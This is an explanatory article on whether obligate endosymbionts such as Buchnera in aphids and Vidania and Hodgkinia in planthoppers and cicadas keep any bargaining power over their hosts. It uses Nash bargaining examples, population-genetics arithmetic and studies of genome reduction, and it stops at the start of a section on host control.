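# Do Necessary Partners Keep Bargaining Power? Evidence from Endosymbionts

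## What would it mean for a necessary partner to have bargaining power?

An endosymbiont is an organism that lives inside the cells or body of a larger organism, its host. More than a tenth of insect species rely on bacteria inside their cells to develop and survive, according to *Developmental Origin and Evolution of Bacteriocytes in the Aphid–Buchnera Symbiosis*. The mitochondria of animal and plant cells descend from bacteria that once lived outside them.

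Many hosts die or fail to reproduce without their endosymbionts (symbionts, for short). Yet many of these bacteria are confined to a single organ, keep only a small part of their ancestors' genes and can't survive anywhere else. Some have disappeared when another microbe colonized the host. So it isn't obvious whether a symbiont gets good terms because its host needs it, or what "good terms" would mean between two organisms that never negotiate.

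### The aphid and its bacterium

The best-known pair is the aphid and the bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola*. Aphids are small insects that feed on plant sap, which is rich in sugar but poor in essential amino acids, the components of protein that animals need and cannot make. *Symbiosis is woman*, a history of women scientists in the field, describes how *Buchnera* makes these amino acids and lives on sugars from the aphid. The bacteria live in large specialised cells called bacteriocytes. Each cell holds thousands of *Buchnera*, each wrapped in a membrane that the aphid makes, according to *Ontogenetic differences in localization of glutamine transporter ApGLNT1 in the pea aphid*. Together the bacteriocytes form an organ, the bacteriome, which lies next to the ovaries.

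Biologists call a partner obligate if it cannot survive or reproduce without the other. The dependence can run one way, but aphids and *Buchnera* depend on each other. *Buchnera* can no longer live outside its host cell, and aphids cured of *Buchnera* fail to reproduce. *Symbiosis as an Adaptive Process and Source of Phenotypic Complexity* (Moran, 2007) notes that these aphids stay sterile even on food that contains the nutrients *Buchnera* normally supplies, because aphid embryos have come to need the bacterium to develop. Many aphids also carry facultative symbionts, which they can live without. *Ecological Mercenaries* (Kucuk, Trendle and colleagues, 2025) counts nine common ones, and these bacteria variously help aphids survive heat, parasitic wasps and fungal disease, though they often harm them in some way.

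In vertical transmission, a host parent, usually the mother, passes the symbiont to her offspring. In horizontal transmission, the symbiont moves between unrelated hosts or arrives from the environment. Facultative symbionts of aphids mostly travel vertically but occasionally reach a new aphid through a shared food plant or a wasp. *Buchnera* is transmitted only vertically. Aphid mothers pass it to their eggs in the sexual phase of the life cycle and directly to the embryos growing inside them in the asexual phase.

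Koga, Meng and colleagues (2012), in *Cellular mechanism for selective vertical transmission of an obligate insect symbiont*, followed the asexual route under the electron microscope. A maternal bacteriocyte expels *Buchnera* cells into the narrow space between itself and a very young embryo, and the rear end of the embryo then engulfs them. Using aphid strains with altered sets of symbionts, they found that the mother's bacteriocytes did not pass on *Serratia*, a facultative symbiont, although the embryo engulfed both *Serratia* and *Buchnera*. They therefore placed the selective step in the mother's cells. Later work suggests that the embryo is more selective than that. In *Vertical Transmission at the Pathogen-Symbiont Interface*, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* multiplied to high numbers in the aphid's body but did not colonise embryos.

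A vertically transmitted symbiont can spend time outside its host. Tortoise beetles depend on a bacterium, *Stammera*, to digest the pectin and cellulose in the leaves they eat. The mother packs the bacteria into small jelly-like spheres and glues these to the outside of each egg, where they stay for about 11 days until the larva hatches and eats them (John Innes Centre, *Beetles build with a yellow pigment gene*, 2026). The partnership is about 60 million years old. *Stammera* has lost so many genes that it can barely survive alone, and it spreads only where the beetle puts it.

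### Needing the function and needing the partner

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because one can withhold something, leave or do harm. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) uses the example of a house sale. If the seller would accept anything above £50,000 and the buyer would pay up to £70,000, they have a surplus of £20,000 to divide, and the share each secures is a measure of that person's power. The shares depend partly on each party's outside option, which is what that party would get if the talks failed.

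The standard rule for the division comes from the mathematician John Nash. Let the partnership produce a total of *S*, and let the host's outside option be worth *a* and the symbiont's *b*. Nash's solution picks the shares *x* and *y* that add up to *S* and make the product (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*) as large as possible. When the partners can divide the total in any way, this gives

*x* = *a* + (*S* − *a* − *b*)/2 and *y* = *b* + (*S* − *a* − *b*)/2.

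Under Nash's bargaining rule, each side gets its outside option plus half of the remaining gain. Nash derived the rule in 1950 from axioms about what a reasonable settlement should look like. The economist Ariel Rubinstein justified the even split in a different way in 1982. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, reaches the same split with a model in which each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises the risk that the deal collapses.

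Suppose a host and its symbiont together gain 100, and neither can get anything elsewhere. Each then receives 50. The symbiont gets no more than half, even though the host would die without it, because the symbiont would also die without the host.

Now suppose another microbe could do the same work, and switching to it would reduce the host's benefit by 10, including everything the newcomer takes for itself. The host's outside option is then 90. Only 10 remains to divide, so the host gets 95 and the symbiont 5, even though the host needs the work as much as before.

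A rival rule, which Muthoo calls the outside option principle, gives slightly different numbers. Under this rule, an alternative affects the split only if it is worth more than what the party would get anyway. A host that already receives 50 gains nothing by leaving for 40, so its threat to leave doesn't change the split. If the host could get 90 elsewhere, the threat is credible, but the symbiont only has to give it 90 to keep it. The table compares the two rules for a symbiont with no outside option of its own.

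| Cost to the host of switching | Nash solution: host / symbiont | Outside option principle: host / symbiont |
|---|---|---|
| No switch possible | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 60 | 70 / 30 | 50 / 50 |
| 10 | 95 / 5 | 90 / 10 |

Muthoo applies the outside option principle to alternatives that a party can choose to take. If an accident might end the relationship, what each side would have afterwards affects the division even if neither would choose to leave, much as in the Nash column. Symbioses do end by accident, for instance when heat kills the bacteria, so the Nash column may fit better, though neither rule was designed for bacteria. Both rules give the same main result, that the symbiont's share never exceeds what the host would lose by replacing it.

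Needing a function is therefore different from needing a particular partner. An aphid on plant sap needs a source of amino acids. It needs *Buchnera* in particular only to the extent that nothing else can supply them, enter the embryo at the right moment and support its development. Those requirements seem to make it difficult to replace *Buchnera* entirely. *E. coli* does not enter the embryo. Cultured strains of *Serratia* did enter embryos when researchers put them into aphids, but the infected embryos did not appear to develop properly. However, a symbiont that is irreplaceable for one task can be easy to replace for another. According to Kucuk and colleagues, aphid lineages have at least six times come to depend on a second bacterium for a vitamin or amino acid that their *Buchnera* no longer provides.

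An outside option for the symbiont would likewise raise its share. If the host had no substitute but the symbiont could earn 20 by living elsewhere, the Nash shares would be 40 for the host and 60 for the symbiont. If the host could get 90 elsewhere and the symbiont 20, the two alternatives would be worth more than the partnership, and they would part. *Buchnera* cannot live outside a host or move to an unrelated one, so any bargaining power it has must come from how hard it is to replace or from what it can do to the aphid from inside.

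### Withholding without intent

Bargaining theory assumes that each party foresees the consequences of its actions and chooses accordingly. Bacteria cannot do this, so they cannot make threats. A symbiont "withholds" only in the sense that a mutation may produce a variant that supplies less, and that variant becomes common only if it leaves more descendants than the variant that supplies the full amount. Moran quotes Darwin's version of this constraint, which is that natural selection cannot produce a change in one species solely for the good of another, although species profit from each other all the time.

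If a mutation makes *Buchnera* release less of an amino acid, the mutant may save energy and divide faster than its neighbours in the same aphid. But the aphid is now short of protein and has fewer daughters, and the mutant can reach the next generation only through those daughters. For illustration, suppose an aphid with ordinary bacteria leaves ten daughters, so half of her bacteria would fill the equivalent of five. An aphid in which half of the bacteria are mutants leaves eight. If the mutants make up 60% of the bacteria she passes on, they fill the equivalent of 4.8 daughters, fewer than the five they would have filled without withholding. If they make up 70%, they fill 5.6, and the mutation spreads even though the aphid is worse off.

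Biologists call a symbiont of this kind a cheater because it benefits from living in a host without benefiting the host in return. In *Microbial evolution and transitions along the parasite–mutualist continuum*, Drew, Stevens and King (2021) conclude that cheaters can turn a partnership into parasitism, but that such reversals appear rare in nature. Strict vertical transmission is probably part of the reason, because it ties the symbiont's success to the host's. It also usually limits each host to a single strain, so a cheater has few rivals to outgrow.

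Cheating also falls short of bargaining, because the cheater gives less without getting more from the host. Withholding would win better terms only if the host's body responded to a shortage by sending extra food or space to the bacteria, and if the extra reached the bacteria that caused the shortage and not just their neighbours. If hosts respond to poor performance by cutting supplies, withholding gets the bacteria worse terms. Only observation can establish which response hosts show, and the results of evolutionary models of bargaining depend largely on this kind of detail.

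A partner may also have little to withhold. Moran points out that an organism can help another species at no loss to itself. If a bacterium sheds a compound that it makes in excess, a mutant that stopped shedding it would save nothing, and selection would not favour the mutant unless the host rewarded the change.

Tan and Shigenobu (2025), in *Targeted disruption of the cls gene in Buchnera aphidicola impairs membrane integrity*, injected aphids with a synthetic molecule that suppresses a *Buchnera* gene needed for the bacterium's cell membrane. The *Buchnera* became misshapen and fewer in number, and the aphids had fewer offspring. This is consistent with the two partners sharing their losses. However, the experiment damaged the bacteria rather than making them withhold anything from the aphids, so it doesn't directly test whether a stingy mutant would lose out.

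The symbionts that spread are not always the ones that serve the host best. In laboratory tests with stinkbugs, strains of *E. coli* that researchers had evolved or engineered to live in the insect outcompeted some of its natural symbionts. *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs* reports that the winning strains could be less beneficial to the host than the symbionts they outcompeted, although they were better than one natural symbiont at both colonising the insect and keeping it alive.

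### Four ways to count how a symbiont fares

Writers on symbiosis often say a partner has "won" or "lost", but they don't always mean the same outcome. At least four outcomes are worth distinguishing: whether the symbiont's lineage survives, how many descendants it has, how much autonomy it keeps (whether it can live, move and reproduce without the host), and how much it influences the host.

*Buchnera* does extremely well on survival. It has lived in aphids for more than 100 million years, and *Mom Knows Best* puts the start of the association between 160 and 280 million years ago. It is also abundant, with thousands of cells in each bacteriocyte and a place in almost every living aphid species. It is harder to say whether it has more descendants than it would have had outside aphids. Drew and colleagues warn that researchers rarely test whether supposedly mutual relationships benefit the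 symbiont, and that in some of them hosts may be exploiting their microbes. Researchers can't run the obvious test on *Buchnera* because there are no free-living *Buchnera* to compare it with.

The aphid's endosymbiont has almost no autonomy. It cannot live outside its host's cells, it has lost most of the genes that a free-living bacterium uses, and it reaches the next generation when the mother's cells expel it beside an embryo.

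Influence, in the sense that matters for bargaining, is an effect on the host that serves the symbiont's interests. A symbiont can also have large effects on its host that do the symbiont no good. *Buchnera*, for example, tolerates heat badly. *Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts* describes how temperatures of 25 to 30 °C lower its numbers in wild pea aphids, and how heat that kills it can leave the aphid infertile. This weakness probably helps determine where aphids can live. But a *Buchnera* cell gains nothing when it dies of heat and the aphid's offspring are lost with it, so the effect is a constraint on the host rather than influence.

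*Buchnera* has at least one effect of that second sort. *A secreted endosymbiont protein essential for colonizing host cells* (*Nature*, July 2026) identifies a protein, SyeA, that *Buchnera* releases into the aphid's cells. It resembles proteins that disease-causing bacteria use to enter cells. SyeA levels peak as *Buchnera* enters the embryo, while actin, which forms part of the cell's internal scaffolding, builds up at the point of entry. When the researchers suppressed the gene for SyeA, colonisation failed, embryos developed badly and the aphid's cells began to destroy the bacteria. Nancy Moran, who led the study, told Irving (2026), in *Publishing in a Leading Journal as Undergraduates*, that the findings suggest *Buchnera* originated as a pathogen.

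This changes Koga and colleagues' account, in which the aphid's cells carry out transmission, because the bacterium also acts on the host and would not otherwise reach the next generation. Still, the embryo also needs *Buchnera*, so the effect serves both partners. The experiments also concerned entry and survival, not how much food the bacterium gets once it is inside. In the study's interpretation, SyeA is a remnant of a more elaborate set of tools for invasion, most of which eroded as the host's control increased. A symbiont can evidently keep some influence over its host without being able to use it to get better terms.

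### What could become of a necessary symbiont

A symbiont has four possible fates, and we have to use the evidence to distinguish them case by case. It may be reduced, losing genes and abilities while its lineage persists. It may be controlled, with the host setting its numbers, location and passage to the next generation. It may be replaced, either entirely or one task at a time. Or it may still be influential, affecting the host in ways that bring the symbiont more than it would otherwise get.

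One lineage can meet several of these fates at once. *Buchnera* has lost most of its genes, is confined within the aphid's cells and in some aphids has lost some of its tasks to other bacteria, yet it still releases SyeA. Replacement also doesn't have to be something the host does for its own benefit. *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont* reports that *Sodalis* bacteria injected into grain beetles wiped out the beetles' ancient symbiont within three generations, even though *Sodalis* at first harmed the beetles.

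Influence is the hardest of the four to establish. Removing the symbiont and watching the host die proves only that the host needs it. A convincing case would show that a symbiont trait changes what the host does, and that symbionts with the trait leave more descendants than those without it because of that change.

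## What happens to symbionts that can no longer live alone?

Bacteria that insects inherit from their mothers have the smallest genomes of any living cells. The smallest known belongs to a bacterium that lives in planthoppers, a group of mostly sap-feeding insects, and has 50,141 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. The smallest genome that researchers have designed for a bacterium that can grow by itself in a rich broth has about ten times as many, and the *E. coli* genome has almost a hundred times as many.

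Over many generations, a symbiont lineage can lose genes, a process called genome reduction. A bacterium that has lost the genes for living alone cannot leave its host, so it has no outside option. Genome reduction can also make the host depend on a partner that works badly, and some hosts have evolved elaborate ways to keep such partners going. Whether this gives the symbiont bargaining power depends on why the genes disappear and who, if anyone, benefits from their loss.

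### How genes disappear

A free-living bacterium carries genes for dealing with changing foods, temperatures and enemies. Conditions inside a host's cells vary much less. If a mutation breaks a gene for digesting a sugar the host never supplies, the symbiont is no worse off, so natural selection does not remove the mutation. Biologists call this relaxed selection.

The broken gene, now a pseudogene, remains for a while. But bacterial mutations delete DNA more often than they insert it, as *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* points out, so DNA that selection no longer preserves eventually disappears. Boyd, James and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria*, compared *Sodalis* bacteria at many stages of this process. The feather lice of doves have repeatedly acquired these bacteria from close relatives of a free-living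 species that has 3,932 protein-coding genes on its chromosome. Only 298 genes still work in all the louse symbionts. The symbionts have similar numbers of working genes, and their genomes differ in size mainly because some lineages have deleted more pseudogenes than others.

Free-living bacteria can reverse the loss of a gene by picking up a working copy from another bacterium. *Buchnera* and similar symbionts can almost never do this, because they pass strictly from mother to offspring and rarely encounter bacteria from other lineages with which they could exchange DNA. Moran therefore describes their losses as irreversible. She also argues that the mode of inheritance matters more to gene loss than living inside a cell does. *Ishikawaella*, a symbiont of certain stinkbugs, lives in the gut, and young stinkbugs swallow it from a deposit their mother leaves on the eggs. It still has a reduced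 genome, because it too passes only from mother to offspring. Some facultative symbionts of aphids, by contrast, occasionally move between hosts and share a host with other strains, and they continue to acquire new genes.

Inheritance also reduces the size of symbiont populations. *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas* (Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues, 2018) gives estimates of about 1,900 *Buchnera* cells per egg in pea aphids and only about 70 to 110 *Tremblaya* cells per egg in some mealybugs. All the symbionts of the next generation descend from these cells. *Heritable symbiosis* (Bennett and Moran, 2015) adds that the size of the symbiont population, for evolutionary purposes, comes to depend largely on the number of hosts, and animals have far smaller populations than free-living bacteria.

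### Why harmful mutations build up

Losing useless genes does no damage, but the same conditions also allow slightly harmful mutations to accumulate in genes that the symbiont and its host still need. These mutations accumulate through genetic drift, random change in gene frequencies that is strongest in small populations.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the probability that a new mutation "fixes", meaning that it spreads until every member of the population carries it. Bacteria are haploid (they have one copy of each gene), and for haploid organisms Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, use the form

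*P* = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*)).

Here *N* is the size of the population and *s* is the mutation's effect on reproduction, which is negative if the mutation is harmful. A neutral mutation, which has no effect, fixes with probability 1/*N* because each of the *N* individuals has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole later population.

Suppose a mutation reduces its carriers' reproduction by 0.0001, so that they leave one fewer descendant in every 10,000. In a population of 1,000, the top of the fraction is 1 − e^0.0002, or about −0.00020, and the bottom is 1 − e^0.2, or about −0.22. The mutation fixes with a probability of 0.00090, compared with 0.001 for a neutral one, so selection reduces its chance of fixing by only a tenth.

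| Population size | Chance that the harmful mutation fixes | Chance for a neutral mutation | Harmful as a share of neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00090 | 0.001 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.000031 | 0.0001 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00001 | 0.000004% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 0.000001 | practically zero |

A population of a million produces a thousand times as many new mutations as a population of a thousand, but this barely offsets odds of that size. Small populations are also worse at repairing damage through selection. In the population of 1,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.0001 fixes at only about 110% of the neutral rate. These population sizes are illustrative. Many insects have large populations, which is probably one reason their symbionts have survived so long.

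Drift can fix a harmful mutation in any small population. Without recombination, the damage is much harder to reverse, and it builds up through a process called Muller's ratchet. *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts* (Allen, Light and colleagues, 2009) describes this process. In a population of 1,000 symbiont lineages, ten might carry no harmful mutations. If, by bad luck, none of those ten leaves descendants, every surviving lineage carries at least one harmful mutation. If lineages could recombine, two with different mutations could produce a descendant with neither. Since they can't, only a mutation that exactly reverses an earlier one could restore the lost type, and such mutations are extremely rare. The least damaged lineages that remain can then disappear in the same way. If nothing slows the process, the symbiont reproduces less and less well and eventually dies out.

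Nancy Moran argued in 1996 that this was happening in *Buchnera* and other endosymbionts. Their genes had evolved faster than those of free-living relatives, and the speed-up was concentrated at sites where a change in the DNA alters the protein. That pattern fits a build-up of mildly harmful mutations better than it fits selection for a particular chemical composition of the DNA. Her collaborator Paul Baumann was sceptical at the time because the aphid symbiosis seemed to work well. In an interview about the paper, published as *Revisiting Moran 1996* (Sridhar 2019), Moran said that far more data had since supported its general conclusion, but conceded that she had blurred the distinction between the ratchet and ordinary drift.

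### The smallest genomes

The most extensive evidence on how far a symbiont's genome can shrink comes from planthoppers. Michalik, Franco and colleagues sequenced DNA from 149 species in 19 families (*Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, 2026). Planthoppers originated about 263 million years ago, and many still carry two bacteria they have inherited since then, *Sulcia* and *Vidania*. Both live in bacteriomes and pass to offspring in the eggs. The team found *Vidania*, usually with *Sulcia*, in 87 of the species and compared the complete genomes of 63 *Sulcia* and 67 *Vidania* strains.

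The team worked back through the family tree to estimate which genes the ancestors had carried. In the last common ancestor of living planthoppers, *Vidania* had at least 169 genes with known functions, including 43 for making seven of the ten amino acids that the insects need. *Sulcia* had at least 164, including nine for making the other three. Both have since lost genes in many lineages, and the team found no case of either gaining one.

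*Sulcia* genomes now range from about 138,000 to 180,000 base pairs, and *Vidania* genomes from 50,141 to about 137,000. The smallest *Vidania* genome, from a planthopper in the genus *Saccharosydne*, has 68 identified protein-coding genes. A slightly larger one, from the planthopper *Malenia bosnica*, has 52,460 base pairs but only 62 such genes. The two strains reached nearly the same state independently, since their hosts' lineages separated about 263 million years ago. Each makes only one amino acid for its host, phenylalanine.

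Phenylalanine probably matters because insects convert it into tyrosine, which they use to harden and darken their outer shell. In a cave-dwelling planthopper, *Meenoplus skotinophilus*, *Vidania* can no longer make phenylalanine but still makes lysine, another component of the shell. Michalik and colleagues suspect that cave insects have less need for a hard, dark shell.

The two smallest genomes otherwise retain little more than parts of the machinery for copying DNA and making proteins. *E. coli* has more than 30 genes for copying its DNA, while *Vidania* strains retain between two and eight. The two smallest genomes also lack all the genes for the enzymes that load amino acids onto the molecules that carry them to the ribosomes. The host presumably supplies these enzymes, as it does for mitochondria, but the researchers have not yet shown this directly.

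The losses were uneven. Some strains have lost less than 5% of the ancestral genes, but 49 genes disappeared on the branch leading to *Saccharosydne* and 40 in the common ancestor of the family that includes *Malenia*. In four of the five lineages where *Vidania* lost the most genes, the insects had also lost *Sulcia*. Other bacteria had often joined these partnerships, and in *Saccharosydne* and *Malenia* the newcomers carry nearly complete sets of genes for making amino acids. Some hosts' way of life had changed. The young of *Malenia*'s family, for instance, feed on fungi, which probably changes what they need from their symbionts.

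One Bulgarian planthopper shows the same association in more detail. Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2024), in *Facultatively intrabacterial localization of a planthopper endosymbiont*, found that the insect carries a third bacterium, which reaches the egg inside *Sulcia*'s cells. The newcomer has about 1,500 working genes and can make seven of the ten essential amino acids. *Sulcia* and *Vidania* have both lost genes in this insect, and *Sulcia*'s chromosome has split into two.

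It isn't always clear whether the newcomer arrived before or after the older symbiont lost its genes. A newcomer may make the older symbiont's genes redundant, so that they decay. Alternatively, the older symbiont may lose a function first, giving hosts with a newcomer an advantage. Michalik and colleagues say they would need to sample more closely related species to establish the order. In the cave planthopper, they found no replacement for nine lost amino acid pathways, though a microbe in tissue they did not sample could supply some of them. In either order, the host comes to need *Vidania* for less, and some descendants of an ancestor that made seven amino acids for its host now make only one.

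### What decay does to the host

Bennett and Moran call the commitment to an inherited, obligate symbiont an evolutionary "rabbit hole", a generally irreversible journey into a world where the usual rules don't apply. In their account, harmful mutations build up in the symbiont through drift, and other mutations spread because they help a symbiont outgrow its neighbours at the host's expense. Selection then favours hosts that can make up for the damage. In mealybugs and in psyllids, another group of sap-feeding insects, the symbionts have lost most of the genes for building their outer envelope, and the insects' own genomes now carry such genes and use them heavily in the bacteriocytes. Once the host performs a task, the symbiont no longer needs its remaining genes for it, so those can decay too.

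The host also loses the ability to live without the symbiont. Aphids have lived with *Buchnera* in every generation for so long that they have accumulated mutations that are harmless while it is present but may be harmful when it is absent. Bennett and Moran compare this to addiction and note that hosts can come to depend in this way even on a harmful microbe. They also suggest that aphids may have lost part of their immune system by accommodating symbionts. Aphids lack several genes that other insects use against bacteria like *Buchnera*, and they are susceptible to bacterial infections when they feed.

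The host's diet can also narrow. Some aphids live in galls, plant swellings where the sap is probably richer in nutrients. In some of these species, *Buchnera* has lost the genes for making nutrients the sap already contains. The loss is harmless as long as the aphids stay in galls, but their descendants may be unable to return to poorer sap.

Heat tolerance provides the clearest example of a small change in a symbiont having a large effect on its host. *Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts* (Dunbar and colleagues, 2007) traced a difference in heat tolerance among pea aphids to one missing base pair in their symbiont *Buchnera*. The deletion is in the DNA that switches on *ibpA*, a gene for a protein that protects other proteins from heat damage. *Buchnera* with the deletion barely makes more of this protein when the temperature rises. After brief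 heat exposure early in life, aphids with this *Buchnera* had almost no symbionts left and produced few or no young, while aphids whose *Buchnera* did not have the deletion continued to reproduce.

In constant cool conditions, however, aphids with the deletion reproduced earlier and faster. The deletion was also fairly common in the wild, at up to 20% in some populations. Selection may therefore favour it in cool places, and it isn't simply damage fixed by drift. The general fragility of *Buchnera*'s proteins is better evidence of decay. Bennett and Moran report that proteins in inherited symbionts work less efficiently and tolerate heat less well than those of free-living relatives. The symbionts also make large amounts of "chaperone" proteins to hold the impaired ones in shape, which uses energy.

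*Extended genomes* suggests that this sensitivity may limit where aphids can live. In the interview with Sridhar, Moran argued that a restricted range also makes host populations small and vulnerable to extinction, though she called the idea hard to prove. If she is right, the process could reinforce itself, since a smaller host population also strengthens drift in the symbiont.

### The cicada symbiont that split

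Cicadas feed on xylem sap, which is even poorer in nutrients than the sap that aphids drink. Most studied species carry *Sulcia* and a second bacterium, *Hodgkinia*. In some cicadas, *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages that need one another. Campbell and colleagues, who had described the splitting in earlier work, summarise how it happens. If an ancestral *Hodgkinia* carries genes A and B, gene A may break in one cell line and gene B in another. The insect still receives the products of both genes while it carries both lines, but neither line is now enough alone, so the cicada must pass both to every egg. Repeated splitting has produced up to six lineages in cicadas of the genus *Tettigades* within about the last 4 million years. In the periodical cicadas, *Magicicada*, which spend many years underground, it has produced possibly dozens over an estimated 5 to 20 million years.

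The lineages occur in unequal numbers. In one Chilean species, *Tettigades chilensis*, only 0.8% of the *Hodgkinia* cells carry a particular gene for making vitamin B12. *No Transcriptional Compensation for Extreme Gene Dosage Imbalance in Fragmented Bacterial Endosymbionts* reports that *Hodgkinia* doesn't appear to use its rare genes more intensively to make up for their scarcity.

If a cicada mother puts too few *Hodgkinia* cells into an egg, a rare lineage may be missing and the offspring may lack an essential nutrient. Campbell and colleagues simulated this and found that, if one cell of each lineage were enough, the minimum number of cells per egg would grow more than 2,000-fold as the symbiont split into 30 lineages of unequal abundance. They then estimated the actual number of cells per egg from microscope images of five or six eggs per species.

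| Cicada | *Hodgkinia* lineages | Average *Hodgkinia* cells per egg | *Hodgkinia* cells per *Sulcia* cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tettigades ulnaria* | 1 | about 4,900 | about 1 |
| *Tettigades chilensis* | 6 | about 12,000 | 2.4 |
| *Magicicada septendecim* | possibly dozens | about 30,200 | 11.2 |

Only the *Magicicada* count differed significantly from the others. The number of *Sulcia* cells, which had not split, did not rise correspondingly. Every egg the team tested contained all the *Hodgkinia* variants they could track. Eggs already receive more unsplit *Hodgkinia* cells than they need, which probably explains why a roughly sixfold increase has been enough. *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas* reports similarly lopsided ratios of about 9.5 to 1 and 13.2 to 1 in two more species, where splitting is suspected but not shown.

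The extra cells take up space and nutrients, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that the remedy could worsen the problem. A larger *Hodgkinia* population contains more mutants, and so has more chances to split further.

### Constraint or influence?

*Hodgkinia*'s split into many lineages has increased the burden on its cicada host but left the typical lineage with fewer cells in each egg. *Magicicada septendecim* places six times as many *Hodgkinia* cells in each egg as *Tettigades ulnaria*, which places about 4,900 cells of its undivided *Hodgkinia*. If *M. septendecim* has about 30 lineages, the number that Campbell and colleagues assumed for a close relative, an average lineage has about 1,000 cells in each egg. The rarest lineages probably have fewer than 50.

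So the splitting of the cicada's symbiont, like *Buchnera*'s sensitivity to heat, constrains the host without giving the symbiont influence over it. Harmful mutations become common because drift overwhelms selection, not because they extract anything from the host. Dependence can arise in the same way. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* argues that obligate dependence may evolve because small populations and a lack of recombination made it inevitable, not because it was advantageous.

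The bargaining model from the previous section leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a host and symbiont together gain 100, and the host could get 40 from a replacement. The Nash shares are 70 for the host and 30 for the symbiont. If decay reduces the joint gain to 60 while the replacement is still worth 40, the shares fall to 50 and 10. Each partner loses 20, which is two thirds of the symbiont's original share but less than a third of the host's.

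When an insect makes envelope components for its bacteria, the bacteria come to depend on the host for one more function that they used to perform themselves. The support could still be seen as better terms for the bacteria, because they save the resources needed to make those components.

Cheaters are a more serious exception. Campbell and colleagues do not rule out that cheating contributes to *Hodgkinia*'s splitting. If so, some lineages did gain at the expense of others, at least for a time, though Bennett and Moran expect selection among hosts to strictly limit such gains. In cool conditions, the *ibpA* deletion benefits *Buchnera*, but only because the aphid reproduces faster, so it gives *Buchnera* no leverage over the aphid.

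### Could gene loss be efficient?

Some biologists would object to the word "decay". A bacterium saves energy by losing a gene it no longer needs, and the result may be a well-adapted specialist. Moran notes that organisms most often lose long pathways that use a lot of energy, which suggests that selection sometimes favours the loss when the product is available from outside.

Boyd and colleagues provide the best support for this view. Their 34 lineages of louse symbionts are effectively replicates of one experiment, because the lice acquired similar bacteria independently and all eat feathers. Feathers are rich in amino acids but lack B vitamins. All the lineages lost the ability to make amino acids for the host but kept the genes for making the vitamins folate and biotin. Where the ancestor had two genes for similar jobs, different lineages often lost different ones but seldom both. For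 example, the enzymes MutM and MutY both help prevent the same kind of DNA damage. All but two of the lineages lack one of them, and none lacks both. Which gene is lost seems to be random, but selection preserves the function.

This is good evidence that genome reduction isn't random, and the near-identical gene sets of the two smallest *Vidania* genomes also support that. But it doesn't show that a reduced genome works as well as the original. A lineage without MutM or MutY still mutates faster than one with both. Efficiency also cannot easily explain heat-sensitive proteins, or a vitamin gene that survives in fewer than one in a hundred *Hodgkinia* cells. Selection and drift probably both operate, with selection protecting what the host needs most and drift degrading the rest.

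Whether a symbiont is an efficient specialist or a damaged one matters less to its bargaining power than one might expect, because the efficient one is no more able to leave. The efficient one does its remaining job well, which may make it harder to replace, but selection has preserved that job because the host needs it.

### Could the decline stop?

Many ancient symbionts survive, which suggests that the ratchet has limits. Tamas, Klasson and colleagues (2002), in *50 million years of genomic stasis in endosymbiotic bacteria*, compared two *Buchnera* genomes whose lineages had separated 50 to 70 million years earlier. They found no rearrangements and no new genes, although individual genes had continued to break and disappear. The gene content and order of *E. coli* and its relatives changed more than 2,000 times as fast.

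Allen and colleagues found signs that the ratchet slows as partnerships age. They measured how quickly one widely shared gene had changed in symbionts of different ages. In *Riesia*, a symbiont of human and chimpanzee lice only 13 to 25 million years old, the gene changed by 19 to 34% per 50 million years. In partnerships older than about 100 million years, the rate was around 1 to 2%. The age of the partnership accounted for 78% of the variation. They argue that each further mutation does more harm to an already damaged symbiont, so selection removes the worst affected hosts more effectively. Silva and Santos-Garcia (2015), in *Slow and Fast Evolving Endosymbiont Lineages*, also found that rates decline over long periods and that they differ up to a thousandfold between lineages.

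Allen and colleagues could not measure population sizes, and they acknowledge that smaller populations in the younger symbionts may explain the pattern instead. Survival could also produce part of it, because partnerships that decayed quickly may not have lasted 100 million years and so would be missing from the older group. In the feather lice, Boyd and colleagues found that a lineage's divergence from its relatives was correlated with its loss of genes for copying and repairing DNA. They found no significant link between divergence and age, but they could date only a few lineages.

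Still, *Buchnera*, *Sulcia* and *Vidania* have survived for more than 100 million years, so decay probably doesn't always end in collapse. Stability seems to last as long as the host's needs stay the same. *Vidania* lost dozens of genes in planthopper lineages with new microbes or new diets, which suggests that a change in those needs can lead to further gene loss. Michalik and colleagues think the tiniest *Vidania* may have reached a new equilibrium, while the periodical cicadas may be heading toward extinction. Some leafhoppers that switched from sap to the contents of leaf cells may no longer need their ancient symbionts, and other insects have replaced theirs with fungi or more recently acquired bacteria.

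## How do hosts control the symbionts they depend on?

A symbiont that has lost the genes for living alone can still multiply faster than is good for its host, because it uses food that the host could put into its own growth or offspring. Whittle, Barreaux and colleagues (2021) note in *Insect-host control of obligate, intracellular symbiont density* that aphid lines with more *Buchnera* did somewhat worse on measures such as fecundity and speed of development.

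Hosts can confine symbionts, ration their supplies, stop them from dividing or digest them. Some hosts also treat symbionts according to what they produce, which biologists call conditional reward. This is the form of control most relevant to symbionts withholding what they produce, because a host that only adjusts the total number of symbionts to its own needs treats productive and unproductive ones alike.

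### Confinement

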